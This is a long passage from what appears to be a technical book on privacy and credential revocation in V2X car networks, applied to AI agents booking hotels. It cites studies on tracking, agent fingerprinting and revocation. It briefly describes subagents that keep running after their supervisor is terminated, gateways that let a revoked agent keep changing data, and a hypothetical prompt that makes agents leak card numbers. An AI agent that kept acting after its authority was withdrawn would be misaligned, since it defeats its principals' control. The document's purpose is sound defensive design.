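Petit, Broekhuis and colleagues, in *Connected Vehicles* (2015), put a V2X transmitter in a security guards' car at the University of Twente for 16 days to test how much someone with only a few radio receivers could learn. They placed one receiver at the main entrance, where five roads meet, and a second where the car couldn't cross between the residential and university areas without passing one of the two. The car sent 2.7 million messages on 411 trips, and the receivers picked up about 2.5% of them. That was enough to place the car in the right area 78% of the time and on the right road 40% of the time. The second figure is more striking because the campus has 35 roads, while a guess between two areas would often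 be right. Using the car's own log, they calculated that receivers at eight of the 21 large intersections would be enough to identify the right road 90% of the time.

These figures assume that the observer recognizes the car whenever it passes a receiver, as it would if the car kept one certificate. Petit and colleagues modeled the effect of changing certificates separately. If the car changed certificates every five minutes, an observer would need 12 receivers to track it as well as eight could track a car that kept one certificate. With a change every five seconds, the observer would need ten receivers to match one. The model favors the car by assuming that three nearby cars always change certificates at the same moment and that nobody can match the old certificate to the new one.

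It is often easy to match a car's old and new certificates. If a lone car changes its certificate, its next message comes from almost the same place at the same speed. Designers therefore proposed mix-zones, areas where cars change certificates out of the observer's sight. In the cryptographic version, a roadside unit gives every car in the zone a shared key, and the cars encrypt their messages while they change certificates. An eavesdropper sees cars enter and leave, but has to guess which car leaving is which car that entered.

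Khodaei and Papadimitratos (2020), in *Cooperative Location Privacy in Vehicular Networks*, simulated a day's traffic in Luxembourg with 25 mix-zones at busy intersections and an eavesdropper beside each. The eavesdropper matched an arriving certificate with a departing one if a car could have driven between the two points in the elapsed time. It correctly linked about 73% of certificates in quiet hours and 62% in the rush hour, when more cars cross together. They propose adding decoy messages that appear to come from other cars in the zones. When half the real cars also sent decoys, the share of certificates the eavesdropper could link over the day fell from about 68% to 18%. Legitimate cars receive a compact list of the decoys so that they don't brake for them.

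A car's messages also include its length and width, which never change. *How well can your car be tracked* (Escher, Sontowski and colleagues, 2021) simulated an observer at 200 junctions, again in Luxembourg, with cars changing certificates on the schedule that a European Commission platform recommends. When the observer used only position and time, 12% of its links were correct, because cars could take several routes between junctions and wait at lights. When it added length and width, to the nearest ten centimeters, 71% were correct. Of the 322,359 cars registered in Luxembourg, 99 had a unique size.

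The observer followed more than 80% of the cars it saw from the first sighting to the last. That figure slightly overstates its tracking ability, because about two-fifths of the cars never changed certificates between sightings. When it had to make two links to follow a car, it succeeded 63% of the time. Escher and colleagues conclude that V2X will reduce drivers' privacy even with changing certificates. The designers of the American system had hoped to add no risk of tracking.

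A car's Wi-Fi can also link its V2X certificates. Many cars have a Wi-Fi hotspot, and its hardware address can stay the same when the certificate changes. Gambigliani Zoccoli, Valgimigli and colleagues (2025), in *RADAR*, simulated 500 vehicles in Modena for 20 minutes, with three antennas that each covered a radius of 50 meters. As a car passes an antenna, its V2X and Wi-Fi signals strengthen and fade together, which lets the attacker pair them. The Wi-Fi address then links the car's certificates at all three antennas, even if the car changed certificates in between. At its best, this method tracked cars twice as well as an earlier one that used only V2X messages. Turning off the V2X radio during a change, which had defeated the earlier method, made little difference.

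### The same leaks in an agent's messages

The network address is an agent's nearest equivalent to the Wi-Fi hotspot. Every connection to the Alder comes from an address that usually stays the same when the agent switches credentials. An agent in a large company's data center may share its address with thousands of customers, and the hotels then learn little from it. A traveler who runs her own agent at home sends every inquiry from an address that few other people use.

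Payment details are more precise but appear less often. A card number links every reservation the traveler makes with it, and the card processor can see the link even if the hotels never compare records. Hotels where she only asked a question never get the number. A deposit is one of the simplest ways to deter the hoarder, but if the traveler pays all her deposits with the same card, the hotels can also use it to link her reservations.

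Timing can connect inquiries that have nothing else in common. If her agent writes to the Alder, the Birch and the Cedar within two seconds, late on a quiet evening, the hotels could group the three messages by their arrival times. An agent's pauses can also be distinctive, because response times vary between models and tools.

The issuer's name and the attributes in a credential each narrow down which agent is showing it, even though neither identifies the agent by itself. They rule out every agent that would have shown a different issuer or different attributes.

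The content of the task is harder to hide, because the hotel has to read it. All three hotels may see the same dates, budget and request for a refrigerator. Her agent may also copy a phrase from her instructions into every message. Flanagan lists other things an agent's requests could reveal, such as a disability, a search for affordable housing, or worries about being able to afford retirement.

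Language models have made this kind of matching much easier. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) shows that they can link pseudonymous online accounts to each other or to real people from what the users post, and do so better than older methods. The attack needs only publicly available models, and it is more likely to succeed with each small detail a user reveals. The accounts in the study had persistent usernames, so each had a history of posts. A single inquiry under a fresh pseudonym contains much less text, but an agent that negotiates for an hour with each of twenty hotels could leave a lot.

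### Recognizing the model, and the person who uses it

An agent's behavior can reveal which model it runs on. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) had 14 models look up answers on Wikipedia and shop on Amazon while a script on each page recorded their clicks, scrolling, keystrokes and pauses. They trained a classifier to identify the model from these records, and the pauses were the most useful clue. The classifier's F1 score, which penalizes both wrong guesses and missed cases, ranged from 45% for the least recognizable model to 96% for the most recognizable, compared with about 7% for random guessing.

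The classifier's average score rose with the number of recorded events, from 27% after ten to 56% after 50 and 72% after 100. The score also depended on the harness, the software a model uses to view and operate a web page. A classifier trained on one harness did little better than chance on another, but training on both brought the score to between 74% and 81%.

Lugoloobi and colleagues tried two defenses, but retraining the classifier overcame both. Random pauses confused the classifier until the researchers retrained it on visits that included such pauses. It then relied more on what the agents clicked and where. Telling every model to follow the same browsing procedure cut the score on one shopping task from 91.7% to 44.3%, but retraining raised it to 95.5%.

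A hotel that recognized the model behind the traveler's agent would still not know who she was, because millions of people may use the same one. Knowing the model narrows down who she might be, especially if few people use it. Lugoloobi and colleagues are more concerned that a malicious site could pick an attack known to work on that model. Their experiment covers only agents that browse web pages. A hotel that exchanged A2A messages with her agent would see no clicks or scrolling, though it could still study the text of the messages and the pauses between them.

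An observer between the traveler and her agent can learn about her even from encrypted messages. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) recorded the size and timing of encrypted traffic from 50 specialized agents. An agent that draws pictures, for example, sends a short description, waits, and then transfers a large file. Their classifier identified the right agent 86.7% of the time.

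Zhang and colleagues then inferred people's occupations from the mix of agents they used. They sorted occupations into 12 groups and counted a success if the right group was among the top three guesses. Chance alone would give a 25% success rate if all groups were equally common. The method succeeded 73.9% of the time for simulated users in the jobs most exposed to language models and 58.9% for simulated users in all jobs. For 49 real people, the success rate was 69.1%, based on which agents they preferred. An internet provider or whoever runs the Wi-Fi where the traveler is staying could make such inferences. The hotels she writes to could not, because they don't see her connection to her own agent.

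### How quickly an anonymity set shrinks

Small facts can identify someone surprisingly fast, and a little arithmetic shows why. One bit of uncertainty is what a yes-or-no question removes if it splits the candidates in half. Picking one person out of N equally likely candidates therefore takes log₂ N bits, and a fact that reduces the group from N people to n removes

log₂ (N / n) bits.

Suppose the Alder knows only that an inquiry came from one of a million people who use agents. Its uncertainty is log₂ 1,000,000, or about 19.9 bits. A credential that names an issuer with only 50 customers removes log₂ 20,000, or about 14.3 bits. Suppose also that five of the 50 are looking for a room in the city that night, and that one of the five needs a refrigerator for medicine.

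| What the Alder learns | People left | Bits removed | Bits left |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent sent the inquiry | 1,000,000 | | 19.9 |
| The issuer has 50 customers | 50 | 14.3 | 5.6 |
| The sender wants a room in the city that night | 5 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| The sender needs a refrigerator for medicine | 1 | 2.3 | 0 |

Even if the credential's cryptography were perfect, the issuer's name would still have caused most of the loss of anonymity. How much anonymity a fact removes depends on what the Alder already knows. If the issuer were a cancer patients' association and half its customers needed refrigerated medicine, learning about the refrigerator after the issuer's name would remove only one bit of anonymity.

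### The operator's own records

The company that runs the traveler's agent has her account, her instructions and every reply from every hotel in one place, so it doesn't need to match anything to track her. It could track her just as well if her agent showed the hotels no credentials.

Carmakers can observe their customers in a similar way. In October 2026 General Motors agreed to pay $220 million to 35 states and the District of Columbia to settle claims that it sold data from its Smart Driver feature. *GM to pay $220m to settle claims it sold Smart Driver data* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes the states' allegations. GM recorded hard braking, high speeds and late-night driving, and sold the data to two brokers, which turned it into driver ratings for insurers. From 2018 it also collected cars' precise locations every three seconds, and from 2019 the location data included an ID linking it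 to a vehicle. GM had told drivers who joined an insurance discount program that it would share only anonymous data, but according to the states it sold identifiable data on everyone enrolled in Smart Driver. The company did not admit wrongdoing.

Law360's *States Say GM Will Pay $220M To Settle Driver Privacy Claims* gives the number of drivers as nearly 10.3 million. According to the complaint, GM earned more than $20 million from the two brokers, or roughly $2 a driver. GM must now get drivers' express consent before it collects or shares such data (Nguyen, 2026, *Attorney General Rayfield Leads States in $220M Settlement With GM*). A separate settlement with California earlier in the year brought the total to $232.75 million (Walford, 2026, *GM Agrees to $232.75 Million in Settlements Over Selling Connected Car Data*).

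Changing V2X certificates would not have protected these drivers, because GM collected the data through its own service in the car. An agent's operator also has direct access to its users' data, and it has more to sell. Its logs show what the traveler wanted, what she could afford and why she was going. Even if the operator never sold the logs, a court could order it to hand them over.

She could run the agent herself, but her inquiries would then come from her home address, and perhaps from an unusual model. An operator could instead delete its logs promptly, or run the model on sealed hardware designed to keep its own staff from reading the conversations. Both depend on the operator keeping its promises or on outsiders being able to check. Laws against selling the data help, though according to the states, GM had been selling driving data since 2015.

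### Countermeasures for each channel

Most of the other leaks have a partial remedy, usually one that moves the information to somebody else or costs time.

| Channel | Countermeasure | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | Send messages through a relay, or from an address that many customers share | The relay's operator sees the real address |
| Payment details | Use a different card number for each hotel | The bank knows all the numbers, and guests usually give a name at check-in |
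| Timing | Spread inquiries over several hours, send them in batches, or add dummy traffic | Slower answers and more data |
| Issuer and attributes | Prove only that some accepted issuer vouched for the agent, and that a value is high enough | The accepted issuers may have few customers between them |
| Content of the task | Ask only what each hotel needs to know, in standard wording | A hotel that supplies the refrigerator has to know about it |
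| Behavior of the model | Use a common model and harness, and exchange fixed forms instead of browsing | Pauses and choices may still differ |

Zhang and colleagues propose dummy packets, batching and reshaped traffic against eavesdroppers, but leave a full evaluation of the overhead to later work. The remedies can also interfere with one another. A traveler who spreads her inquiries over an evening may lose the room she wants, and if she uses a relay with only a few users, her messages can be linked almost as easily as they could by an address.

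### Are unlinkable credentials pointless?

With so many other leaks, one could argue that unlinkable credentials aren't worth having:

1. An observer can link two actions if any channel links them.
2. Some channel other than the credential nearly always links an agent's actions.
3. Making the credential unlinkable therefore leaves observers able to link nearly everything they could link before.
4. Unlinkable credentials take more computing, and they make it harder to ban an agent or bill its operator.
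5. Hotels and operators should therefore use permanent names, which are simpler.

The first premise is true. The second is close to true for completed bookings, where the guest gives a name and a card, but weaker for inquiries, which are most of what an agent sends. Escher and colleagues' observer was wrong about seven times in eight when it had only the cars' positions and times, and it needed their sizes to do better. An agent that uses a shared address, keeps its attributes vague and asks ordinary questions might be as hard to follow as those cars.

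The third step doesn't follow even if some channel always leaks, because some links are better than others. A permanent name would let a data broker match every guest at every hotel with a single database query and almost no errors, even in logs from years ago. Matching by wording and timing takes more work and produces mistakes. If 71% of a broker's links were correct, as in Luxembourg, nearly three in ten would put one person's inquiry in someone else's file.

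The argument would also rule out every other precaution. A relay is pointless if the credential links the traveler's messages, as are separate card numbers if her address links them. Each precaution helps only when the other channels reveal fairly little, so a permanent name in the credential would make the rest useless.

Defenders of unlinkable credentials usually reply that the credentials make it hard to track everyone, even if a determined observer can still follow one person. An acquaintance who knew about the traveler's illness and her travel dates could probably pick out her inquiries from the hotels' logs, and no credential would prevent that. A company that wanted to track every traveler would not start with such knowledge.

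The evidence from cars only partly supports this reply. In Petit and colleagues' model, an observer needs 50% more receivers when cars change certificates every five minutes. They estimated that enough receivers to follow cars throughout the city of Enschede would cost about €327,000, or a tenth of that with cheaper hardware, and each receiver picks up every passing car. Spending 50% more would not deter a government or a large company.

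For agents, the extra cost depends mainly on how much a broker must spend to compare millions of conversations, and language models are lowering that expense. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* also suggests that AI companies will struggle to block such use, because the attack consists of harmless-looking requests to summarize, search and rank text. Agents can make the comparison harder by writing less. The traveler's agent could ask all twenty hotels only about dates and prices, and mention the refrigerator only to the two or three she might book.

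## Revoking an agent's credentials without exposing its past

Unlinkable credentials protect the hoarder as well as the traveler. Once an agent is known to be hoarding rooms, the hotels need all of its names to stop working, including those it hasn't used yet. They also need to shut it out without learning where it has been, because it may belong to someone innocent. Suppose an attacker hijacks the traveler's own agent on Friday and hoards rooms with it. The hotels have good reason to refuse the agent from then on, but not to learn that it asked about a cancer clinic on Tuesday. *Scalable & Resilient Vehicle-Centric Certificate Revocation List Distribution in Vehicular Communication Systems* (2020) argues similarly that drivers should keep their earlier privacy even when a revocation is justified.

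To revoke a credential is to cancel it before its expiry date, so that verifiers stop accepting it. Three other ways of ending an agent's access are easy to confuse with revocation:

- Expiry. The credential stops working on a date that the issuer fixed when signing it, whatever the holder has done since.
- Refusal to renew. The issuer gives the holder no new credentials, but the ones it already has work until they expire.
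- Stopping the agent. The operator shuts the program down. Its credentials remain valid, so a copy or a thief can still use them.

If every agent had one permanent name, publishing that name would be enough to revoke it. But a car in the SCMS may hold 3,120 certificates with nothing visible in common. Listing the one it used to send a false warning leaves the other 3,119 working, and the system prevents any single organization from knowing which those are.

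### Linkage values

The SCMS gets around this with a number in each pseudonym certificate, called a linkage value. The numbers look random, but anyone who has two secret seeds can compute them. Each of the two linkage authorities holds one seed for the car. Brecht and colleagues describe how the authorities produce the values:

1. Each linkage authority picks a random 16-byte seed for the car.
2. For each later week, it hashes the previous week's seed together with its own ID to get a new seed. Nobody can reverse the hash, so the seed for week 10 gives the seed for week 11 but not the one for week 9.
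3. For each of the car's certificates that week, it scrambles the certificate's number with a cipher, using the week's seed as the key, and keeps nine bytes of the result.
4. The certificate authority combines the two nine-byte results and puts the combination in the certificate.

For linkage authority a, week i and certificate j, this is:

seedₐ(i) = H(IDₐ, seedₐ(i − 1))

valueₐ(i, j) = E(seedₐ(i), j)

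linkage value(i, j) = value₁(i, j) ⊕ value₂(i, j)

The symbol ⊕ stands for XOR, which compares two strings of bits and writes a 1 wherever they differ, so 0110 ⊕ 1010 = 1100. Someone who knows only 0110 can't predict the result, because the other string could be anything. So neither linkage authority can recognize the car's certificates by itself. The registration authority passes along both values encrypted, so it can't read them.

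Suppose that in week 10 the misbehavior authority, which decides whom to revoke, wants to shut out a car and has one of its certificates. It asks the certificate authority for a hash of the request that led to that certificate. It sends the hash to the registration authority, which recognizes the car and makes sure that it receives no new certificates. The registration authority returns two encrypted references, one for each linkage authority, without revealing which car it is. Each linkage authority decrypts its own reference and supplies its week 10 seed for the car. The misbehavior authority then publishes both seeds on a signed revocation list.

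Every other car can now compute the revoked car's linkage values for week 10 and all later weeks, and ignore any message whose certificate contains one. Nobody can use the seeds to compute the values for week 9, a property called backward privacy. This protection covers only earlier weeks, so the seeds also expose any certificates the car used earlier in week 10. If the authorities used a weekly seed to revoke the traveler's hijacked agent on Friday, the hotels could link Tuesday's question about the clinic to the agent. Agents would therefore need a new seed every day or every hour.

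### The size of the list, and what it does to a revoked car

The SCMS lists an eight-byte ID for each certificate that has no linkage values. Listing a car's three-year supply of pseudonym certificates this way would take 3,120 × 8 = 24,960 bytes.

| Method | One revoked car | 10,000 revoked cars |
|---|---|---|
| List every certificate for three years | 25 KB | 250 MB |
| Publish two seeds | About 40 bytes | About 400 KB |

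The two seeds take 32 bytes, and the rest is overhead. A list of seeds is about 600 times smaller, but it still grows with the number of revoked cars. Brecht and colleagues expect every car to have room for at least 10,000 entries, but 10,000 is only one in 30,000 of the planned 300 million vehicles. If the authorities revoked 1% of those vehicles, the list would have three million entries and take about 120 MB. Brecht and colleagues suggest tagging entries by location or by how serious the misbehavior was, so that a car with little storage can keep the ones that matter most to it.

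Cars would also have to get the list without a reliable connection. Brecht and colleagues favor letting cars pass it to one another as they drive by, and cite a simulation in which a single roadside unit supplied the whole Zurich area within a few hours.

The linkage value adds nine bytes to every certificate, which matters on a crowded radio channel. In *Pseudorandom pseudonym implicit certificates for network-efficient V2X communications*, Trabucco and Ferretti remove it by adapting the single-authority design of Trabucco and colleagues to more compact certificates, saving 66 bits per message. To revoke a car, the authority publishes the master certificate from which the car's other certificates derive. Agents' messages are mostly text, so giving up separate authorities for such a small saving would make no sense for them.

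A more serious drawback of publishing the seeds is that anyone with a radio receiver can then compute the car's linkage values and follow it for as long as it keeps transmitting, even if its only problem is a faulty sensor. Brecht and colleagues also offer no way to undo a listing. To rejoin, the car needs a complete wipe and a new enrollment in a secure setting. Even if the authority deleted the entry, it couldn't take back seeds that others had already copied.

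Wrongful or hasty revocations would do less harm if authorities could suspend a device first. *CATS* (Asavisanu, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for self-driving cars that share sensor data. A car that loses its neighbors' trust is quickly marked "untrusted". Other cars ignore its data when they drive but keep checking it, so a car that has recovered can regain their trust. A ban requires complaints from separate periods. For agents, *Agent-ZTA* (2026) similarly separates the authority someone has granted an agent from the part the agent may currently use. The Alder could answer a suspect agent's questions while refusing its unpaid reservations.

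### Other ways to shut out a holder

The simplest alternative is to issue short-lived credentials and stop renewing them for anyone who misbehaves. A revoked car can then keep using its certificates until they expire. *A Survey of Security and Privacy Issues in V2X Communication Systems* (2022) puts this delay at up to seven days for a car that stores one week's certificates, and notes that the method can't work for a car that already has three years' worth.

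European designs for cars have tended to revoke credentials by refusing to renew them, and the standards were slow to settle on any other method. *The Key to Intelligent Transportation* found them inconclusive about revoking pseudonyms in 2016. In 2019, Verheul, Hicks and Garcia reported in *IFAL* that the European standards body ETSI still hadn't finalized a mechanism. They propose giving each car a lifetime supply of certificates that it can't use without activation codes. Each code unlocks all the car's certificates for a fixed period, called an epoch. A code is 128 bits long and, with its labels, fits in a 28-character text message. A misbehaving car gets no more codes, so it can't use its certificates after the epoch ends. Revocation doesn't make the car easier to follow, because nobody publishes anything about it.

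An authority can also send a command to the car itself. *Secure Vehicular Communication Systems* (2009) describes a signed "kill" command to the car's security chip, but an attacker who controls the chip's communications can block it. In *Formal Analysis of V2X Revocation Protocols* (2017), the chip is meant to receive a regular signal called a heartbeat, which can include the revocation order. An attacker who blocks the order must then block the heartbeat too, and the chip can detect that it is missing. Both methods rely on a chip that the owner can't tamper with. Someone who runs an agent on an ordinary computer can ignore the command.

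Online services often use status lists instead. The issuer gives each credential a position in a long string of bits and changes the bit at that position from 0 to 1 to revoke it. The hotel downloads the whole string, so the issuer doesn't learn which credential the hotel is checking. But the hotel has to know the position, which identifies the credential every time the agent shows it. If the hotel asks the issuer about each credential, it gets an up-to-date answer, but the issuer learns that the traveler's agent is dealing with that hotel.

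An accumulator lets an agent prove that its credential is still valid without revealing which one it is. The issuer assigns each credential a prime number and combines the primes of all valid credentials into a single public number. Suppose the primes are 3, 7 and 13. The issuer raises 2 to the power 3 × 7 × 13 and takes the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 8. The holder of 3 gets a private number called a witness, in this case 2, and can show that 2³ = 8. To revoke 13, the issuer recomputes the public number without it and gets 2. The holder of 3 then needs a new witness, 29, because 29³ leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 33. The revoked holder can't get a new witness. Real accumulators use enormous numbers, and the agent proves in zero knowledge that it has a matching prime and witness, so the verifier learns only that the credential is valid. However, every holder of a valid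 credential has to update its witness after a revocation.

Anonymous blocklists go further by letting a hotel ban a misbehaving agent without the issuer's help. The agent's credential contains a secret number s. At each visit, the agent picks a random curve point R, sends R and T = sR, and proves that it computed T from the secret in its credential. If the visitor turns out to be the hoarder, the Alder lists R and T. Every later visitor must prove in zero knowledge that its own secret doesn't turn the listed R into the listed T, which the hoarder can't do under any name. The listed pair doesn't help the Alder recognize the hoarder's earlier visits, because those used different random points. But each visitor needs a small proof for every entry, so a list of 10,000 entries requires 10,000 proofs.

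| Method | Delay before it takes effect | Data needed | What the hotel learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published seeds | Until the hotel gets the new list | About 40 bytes per revoked holder | All later uses by a revoked holder |
| Refusing renewal | Until existing credentials expire | New credentials for every honest holder | Nothing more |
| Activation codes | Up to one epoch | One short code per honest holder per epoch | Nothing more |
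| Status list | Until the hotel gets the new list | One bit per credential issued | A position that links repeated uses |
| Asking the issuer | None, if the issuer answers | One exchange per use | Whether the credential is valid (the issuer learns where the agent used it) |
| Accumulator | Until the hotel gets the new public number | New witnesses for all honest holders | Only that the credential is valid |
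| Anonymous blocklist | Until the hotel adds the entry | Proofs that grow with the list | Only that the holder isn't listed |

### Agents can renew often

Brecht and colleagues note that cars wouldn't need revocation lists if they could request new certificates frequently. Cars connect too rarely for that, but agents are online whenever they work, so refusing renewal suits them much better. The traveler's agent could fetch twenty certificates when it starts a search, each valid for an hour. If somebody then hijacked it, the issuer could shut it out within an hour by refusing renewal, without publishing anything about her. To restore her access, the issuer would only have to start renewing again.

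An hour is still long enough to reserve forty rooms. Five-minute certificates would reduce the damage, but an agent that works all day would need twelve times as many renewals, and if the issuer's servers failed, every honest agent would have to stop within five minutes. A limit on unpaid reservations is a better safeguard because it works before anyone notices the hoarder.

Anonymous credentials that last for months need another revocation method. An accumulator works well if the issuer decides whom to revoke, and a blocklist works well if each hotel wants to decide for itself. *Secure Vehicular Communication Systems* describes a way to compress revocation lists that occasionally rejects credentials that haven't been revoked. Such errors may be more tolerable for agents than for cars, because a rejected agent could try again under another name.

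### Subagents

Shutting out an agent doesn't automatically shut out the subagents it has started. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes subagents that keep running unsupervised after someone terminates their supervisor agent, and recommends passing the stop signal down to them. If that signal fails, requiring a heartbeat to renew credentials can limit the damage, because, as Zhu and Wang (2026) note in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, an agent then can't keep its authority for long after losing its controller.

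Deciding how far down a revocation should reach is harder. Suppose the traveler's agent and her employer's booking agent use the same subagent to compare prices, and she withdraws her agent's permission to use it. A rule that cuts off the subagent and everything below it would also interrupt the employer's work. A rule that covers only the subagents in one company's records would miss any that another company runs.

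Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define the correct result by treating delegations as arrows in a diagram that starts from trusted authorizers. An agent has authority if it can be reached by following at least one unbroken path of arrows. If G is the diagram and e the withdrawn delegation, the agents that should lose their authority are

reach(G) ∖ reach(G without e),

that is, those that were reachable before the withdrawal and aren't afterwards. The price-comparison subagent stays, because the employer's arrow still leads to it.

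They tested this on 25 combinations of workflows and inputs built with LangGraph, a popular toolkit for agents. In 13 of them, at least one agent had more than one authorizer. Cutting off everything below a withdrawn delegation wrongly stopped the shared agent in all 320 cases where another authorizer remained. Ending the revocation at a company's boundary missed at least one agent in each of the 880 cases where the loss of authority should have crossed it. Because they built the workflows themselves, these figures don't show how often such cases arise in ordinary use.

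If the traveler and her employer drop the subagent at the same moment, a system that considers each withdrawal separately will count the other as still authorizing it, and so revoke nothing. In random diagrams, handling withdrawals separately left some agent with authority it should have lost in about 21% of cases.

To check who has lost authority with this method, the Alder needs signed evidence of who authorized whom. In the tests, that evidence took up about two-thirds as much data as the entire diagram. The hotel could learn from it who the subagent's other clients are, and Liu and colleagues do not solve the problem of confidentiality.

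### Actions already under way

Suppose the traveler's agent asks the Birch to hold a room and turn the hold into a paid booking at midnight. At eleven the traveler changes her mind, cancels the task and revokes the agent's token, and the operator shuts the agent down. All three steps succeed, but the Birch still charges her at midnight because its system accepted the instruction earlier and doesn't check the token again.

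Zhu and Wang, who analyze cases of this kind, point out that canceling a task under A2A or MCP only requests that it stop. Their design for a reliable shutdown has three steps. First, a central record marks the authorization as ended, so that nobody can issue new permissions under it. Next, each system that could still act installs a "fence", a check at the moment of action that rejects anything relying on the old authorization. Finally, each system reports what it accepted before its fence went up, and a coordinator matches sent messages with received ones to find any still in transit. If a system doesn't answer, the coordinator must report the result as uncertain and can't assume success after a delay.

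In their small set of tests, a scheduled action still went through after cancellation alone, and also after the central record changed but no fence was in place. With fences, the action failed. A worker that also serves the employer may continue only after it explicitly switches to the employer's authorization, so that it can't keep spending the traveler's money. None of this reverses a charge the Birch made before the fence was in place. The coordinator also needs a list of every place the traveler's authorization reached, the kind of record unlinkable credentials are meant to avoid.

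A revocation may not take effect as soon as it is received. In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) studied gateways, the programs that decide which agents may use tools and databases. Gateways often keep their own copies of permissions to save time. The paper divides a revocation into six stages: (1) the issuer records it, (2) the issuer queues a message, (3) the issuer gets an acknowledgment, (4) a receiver stores the message, (5) every gateway enforces the revocation, and (6) no forbidden action takes effect. Many systems report success after the third or fourth stage, before every gateway enforces the revocation.

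To test the difference, Liu and colleagues set up eight gateways on a network of 16 machines, with two receivers that each passed revocations to four gateways. They blocked only the connection between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver acknowledged and stored the revocation, but its four gateways did not receive it. Of 225 calls made afterwards with the revoked permission, 112 went through, and each changed a file or a database. The result was the same in all 30 rounds and when they repeated the experiment on new machines. Nearly half the calls went through because the blocked receiver served half the gateways, so the share isn't an estimate of how often revocations fail. Once the connection was restored, the gateways refused all 225 calls.

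Another test used a live agent that could react to what happened. When the revocation reached the gateways, all 31 of the agent's further attempts failed. When the revocation stopped at the receiver, the gateways allowed all 344 of the agent's further calls, 145 of which changed data.

Liu and colleagues also simulated ten ways of getting revocations to 1,000 gateways. When a fifth of direct messages were suppressed, messaging each gateway and letting gateways share revocations that others had missed allowed about 0.9 forbidden calls per gateway and took eight messages per gateway. Having gateways read a shared log every ten seconds took six messages per gateway but allowed about 50 forbidden calls. Asking the issuer about every call took 600 messages per gateway, and refusing calls whenever the issuer didn't answer also turned away a fifth of legitimate calls. A hotel could reasonably rely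 on its stored copy for questions about breakfast and ask the issuer before accepting a large payment.

### A flaw in every copy of a model

Suppose researchers discover a sentence that makes any agent built on a certain model reveal its user's card number. Millions of people may rely on that model, and none of them has done anything wrong. An authority that wants to contain the flaw has to choose what to revoke:

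| What the authority revokes | Who loses access | What may still get through |
|---|---|---|
| One instance's credential | One principal, for one task | Other copies with the same flaw |
| One principal's credential | That person, whichever agent she uses | Everyone else's agents |
| An operator's enrollment | All the operator's customers | Other operators that use the model |
| The model's certificate | Everyone whose agent runs on the model | Operators who lie about their model |

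Only the last fits the flaw, and it affects by far the most people. The SCMS has a similar problem when someone compromises an enrollment authority, because revoking the authority invalidates the enrollment of every device under it. Brecht and colleagues recommend wiping and re-enrolling each device in a secure setting, since there may be no sure way to tell honest devices from malicious ones. They allow remote re-enrollment after the loss of a root authority if there is evidence that the devices' enrollment authority is sound.

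Agents can recover more easily if their credentials separate facts about the model from facts about the operator and the principal. The operator could switch to a repaired model and get a new certificate for it the same day, while the traveler kept her standing and her unspent reservations. In the meantime, hotels could refuse only what the flaw makes dangerous. The Alder, for example, might still tell her agent whether it has a refrigerator but ask her to enter her card number herself. Someone who runs an open model at home may have no repaired model to switch to, and would depend on such partial measures for longer.

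Revoking a model doesn't require anyone to identify its users. But if agents had to name their model to every hotel, they would give away another clue to who those users are. An agent could instead prove in zero knowledge that its model has a current certificate, without revealing which model it is.

### Limiting each revoker to its own devices

A body that can revoke millions of agents' credentials is a target for attackers. Brecht and colleagues warn that someone who broke into the SCMS could revoke large numbers of innocent cars. They limit the damage by specifying in each certificate who may revoke it. The certificate identifies an authority in its own chain and a numbered series of revocation lists, and a receiver looks for the certificate only in that series. An attacker who steals the signing key for one series can therefore revoke only the devices that belong to it. The proof of concept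 has one series for cars' pseudonym certificates, another for roadside equipment and vehicles' identification certificates, and separate ones for enrollment certificates and for the system's own components.

Separate series also let whoever has jurisdiction over a fleet decide whether to revoke it and publish lists as often as that fleet needs them. A single body might hesitate to revoke a police fleet or another company's equipment for fear of being sued. A central store combines the current lists into one file, so cars can get them all from one place.

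Agent certificates could work the same way. A Korean operator's certificates might name a Korean revoker, so a compromised or politically motivated revoker in Ohio couldn't revoke them. The Alder could still turn away any agent it chose, but it couldn't cancel the agent's credentials at the Birch. However, each revoker would have to cover a large group of agents. If every small developer had its own revoker, the hotels could use the revoker's name to sort the traveler's inquiries, just as they could use her issuer's. The SCMS proof of concept avoids this by putting the pseudonym certificates of all makes of car in the same series.

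## Detecting misbehavior and deciding who is revoked

Before the hotels can shut out the hoarder, someone has to establish that it is hoarding, and its credentials can't show that. A certificate shows that an approved device signed a message, but not that the message is true. As Medam (2026) points out in *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles*, a compromised car with valid credentials can keep broadcasting false positions that pass every cryptographic check.

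Brecht and colleagues describe a car that someone has altered to report its position three meters to the left of where it really is. In a country that drives on the right, oncoming cars receive properly signed messages that place it in their lane, and they warn their drivers of a collision that isn't going to happen. A faulty satellite receiver could produce the same messages, so "misbehavior" in V2X covers malfunctions as well as attacks.

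### From a false position to a revocation

Detection begins in the cars that receive the messages. Each car checks whether a message is plausible, for example whether the sender has jumped sideways or whether its reported speed matches its change of position. It can also compare the message with its own radar and cameras. The car has little time, so Medam proposes a design, not yet tested, in which it decides within 10 milliseconds whether to accept a message, drop it, quarantine it or pass it to a roadside unit, which could combine what several cars' sensors detect. The car would pass on doubtful messages, since dropping a genuine emergency-braking alert is also dangerous.

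Local checks protect only the car that runs them. To have the sender of suspicious messages excluded everywhere, the car sends a report to the misbehavior authority. The report contains the messages, the certificates that came with them, and the reporting car's own certificate and signature. The car encrypts the report so that only the misbehavior authority can read it, and sends it through the registration authority, which mixes it with other cars' reports. Without the mixing, the misbehavior authority could work out a car's route from its reports.

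Suppose some cars report receiving a false position from another car on Monday, and others report the same on Thursday. The false messages carry different certificates, but cars change certificates, so the misbehavior authority can't tell whether one car is a persistent offender or two cars each had a passing fault. It asks the certificate authority for the encrypted numbers behind the two certificates' linkage values. It then shows one linkage authority that authority's numbers and asks whether they belong to the same device. The linkage authority need only answer yes or no, and nobody has to identify the car at this stage.

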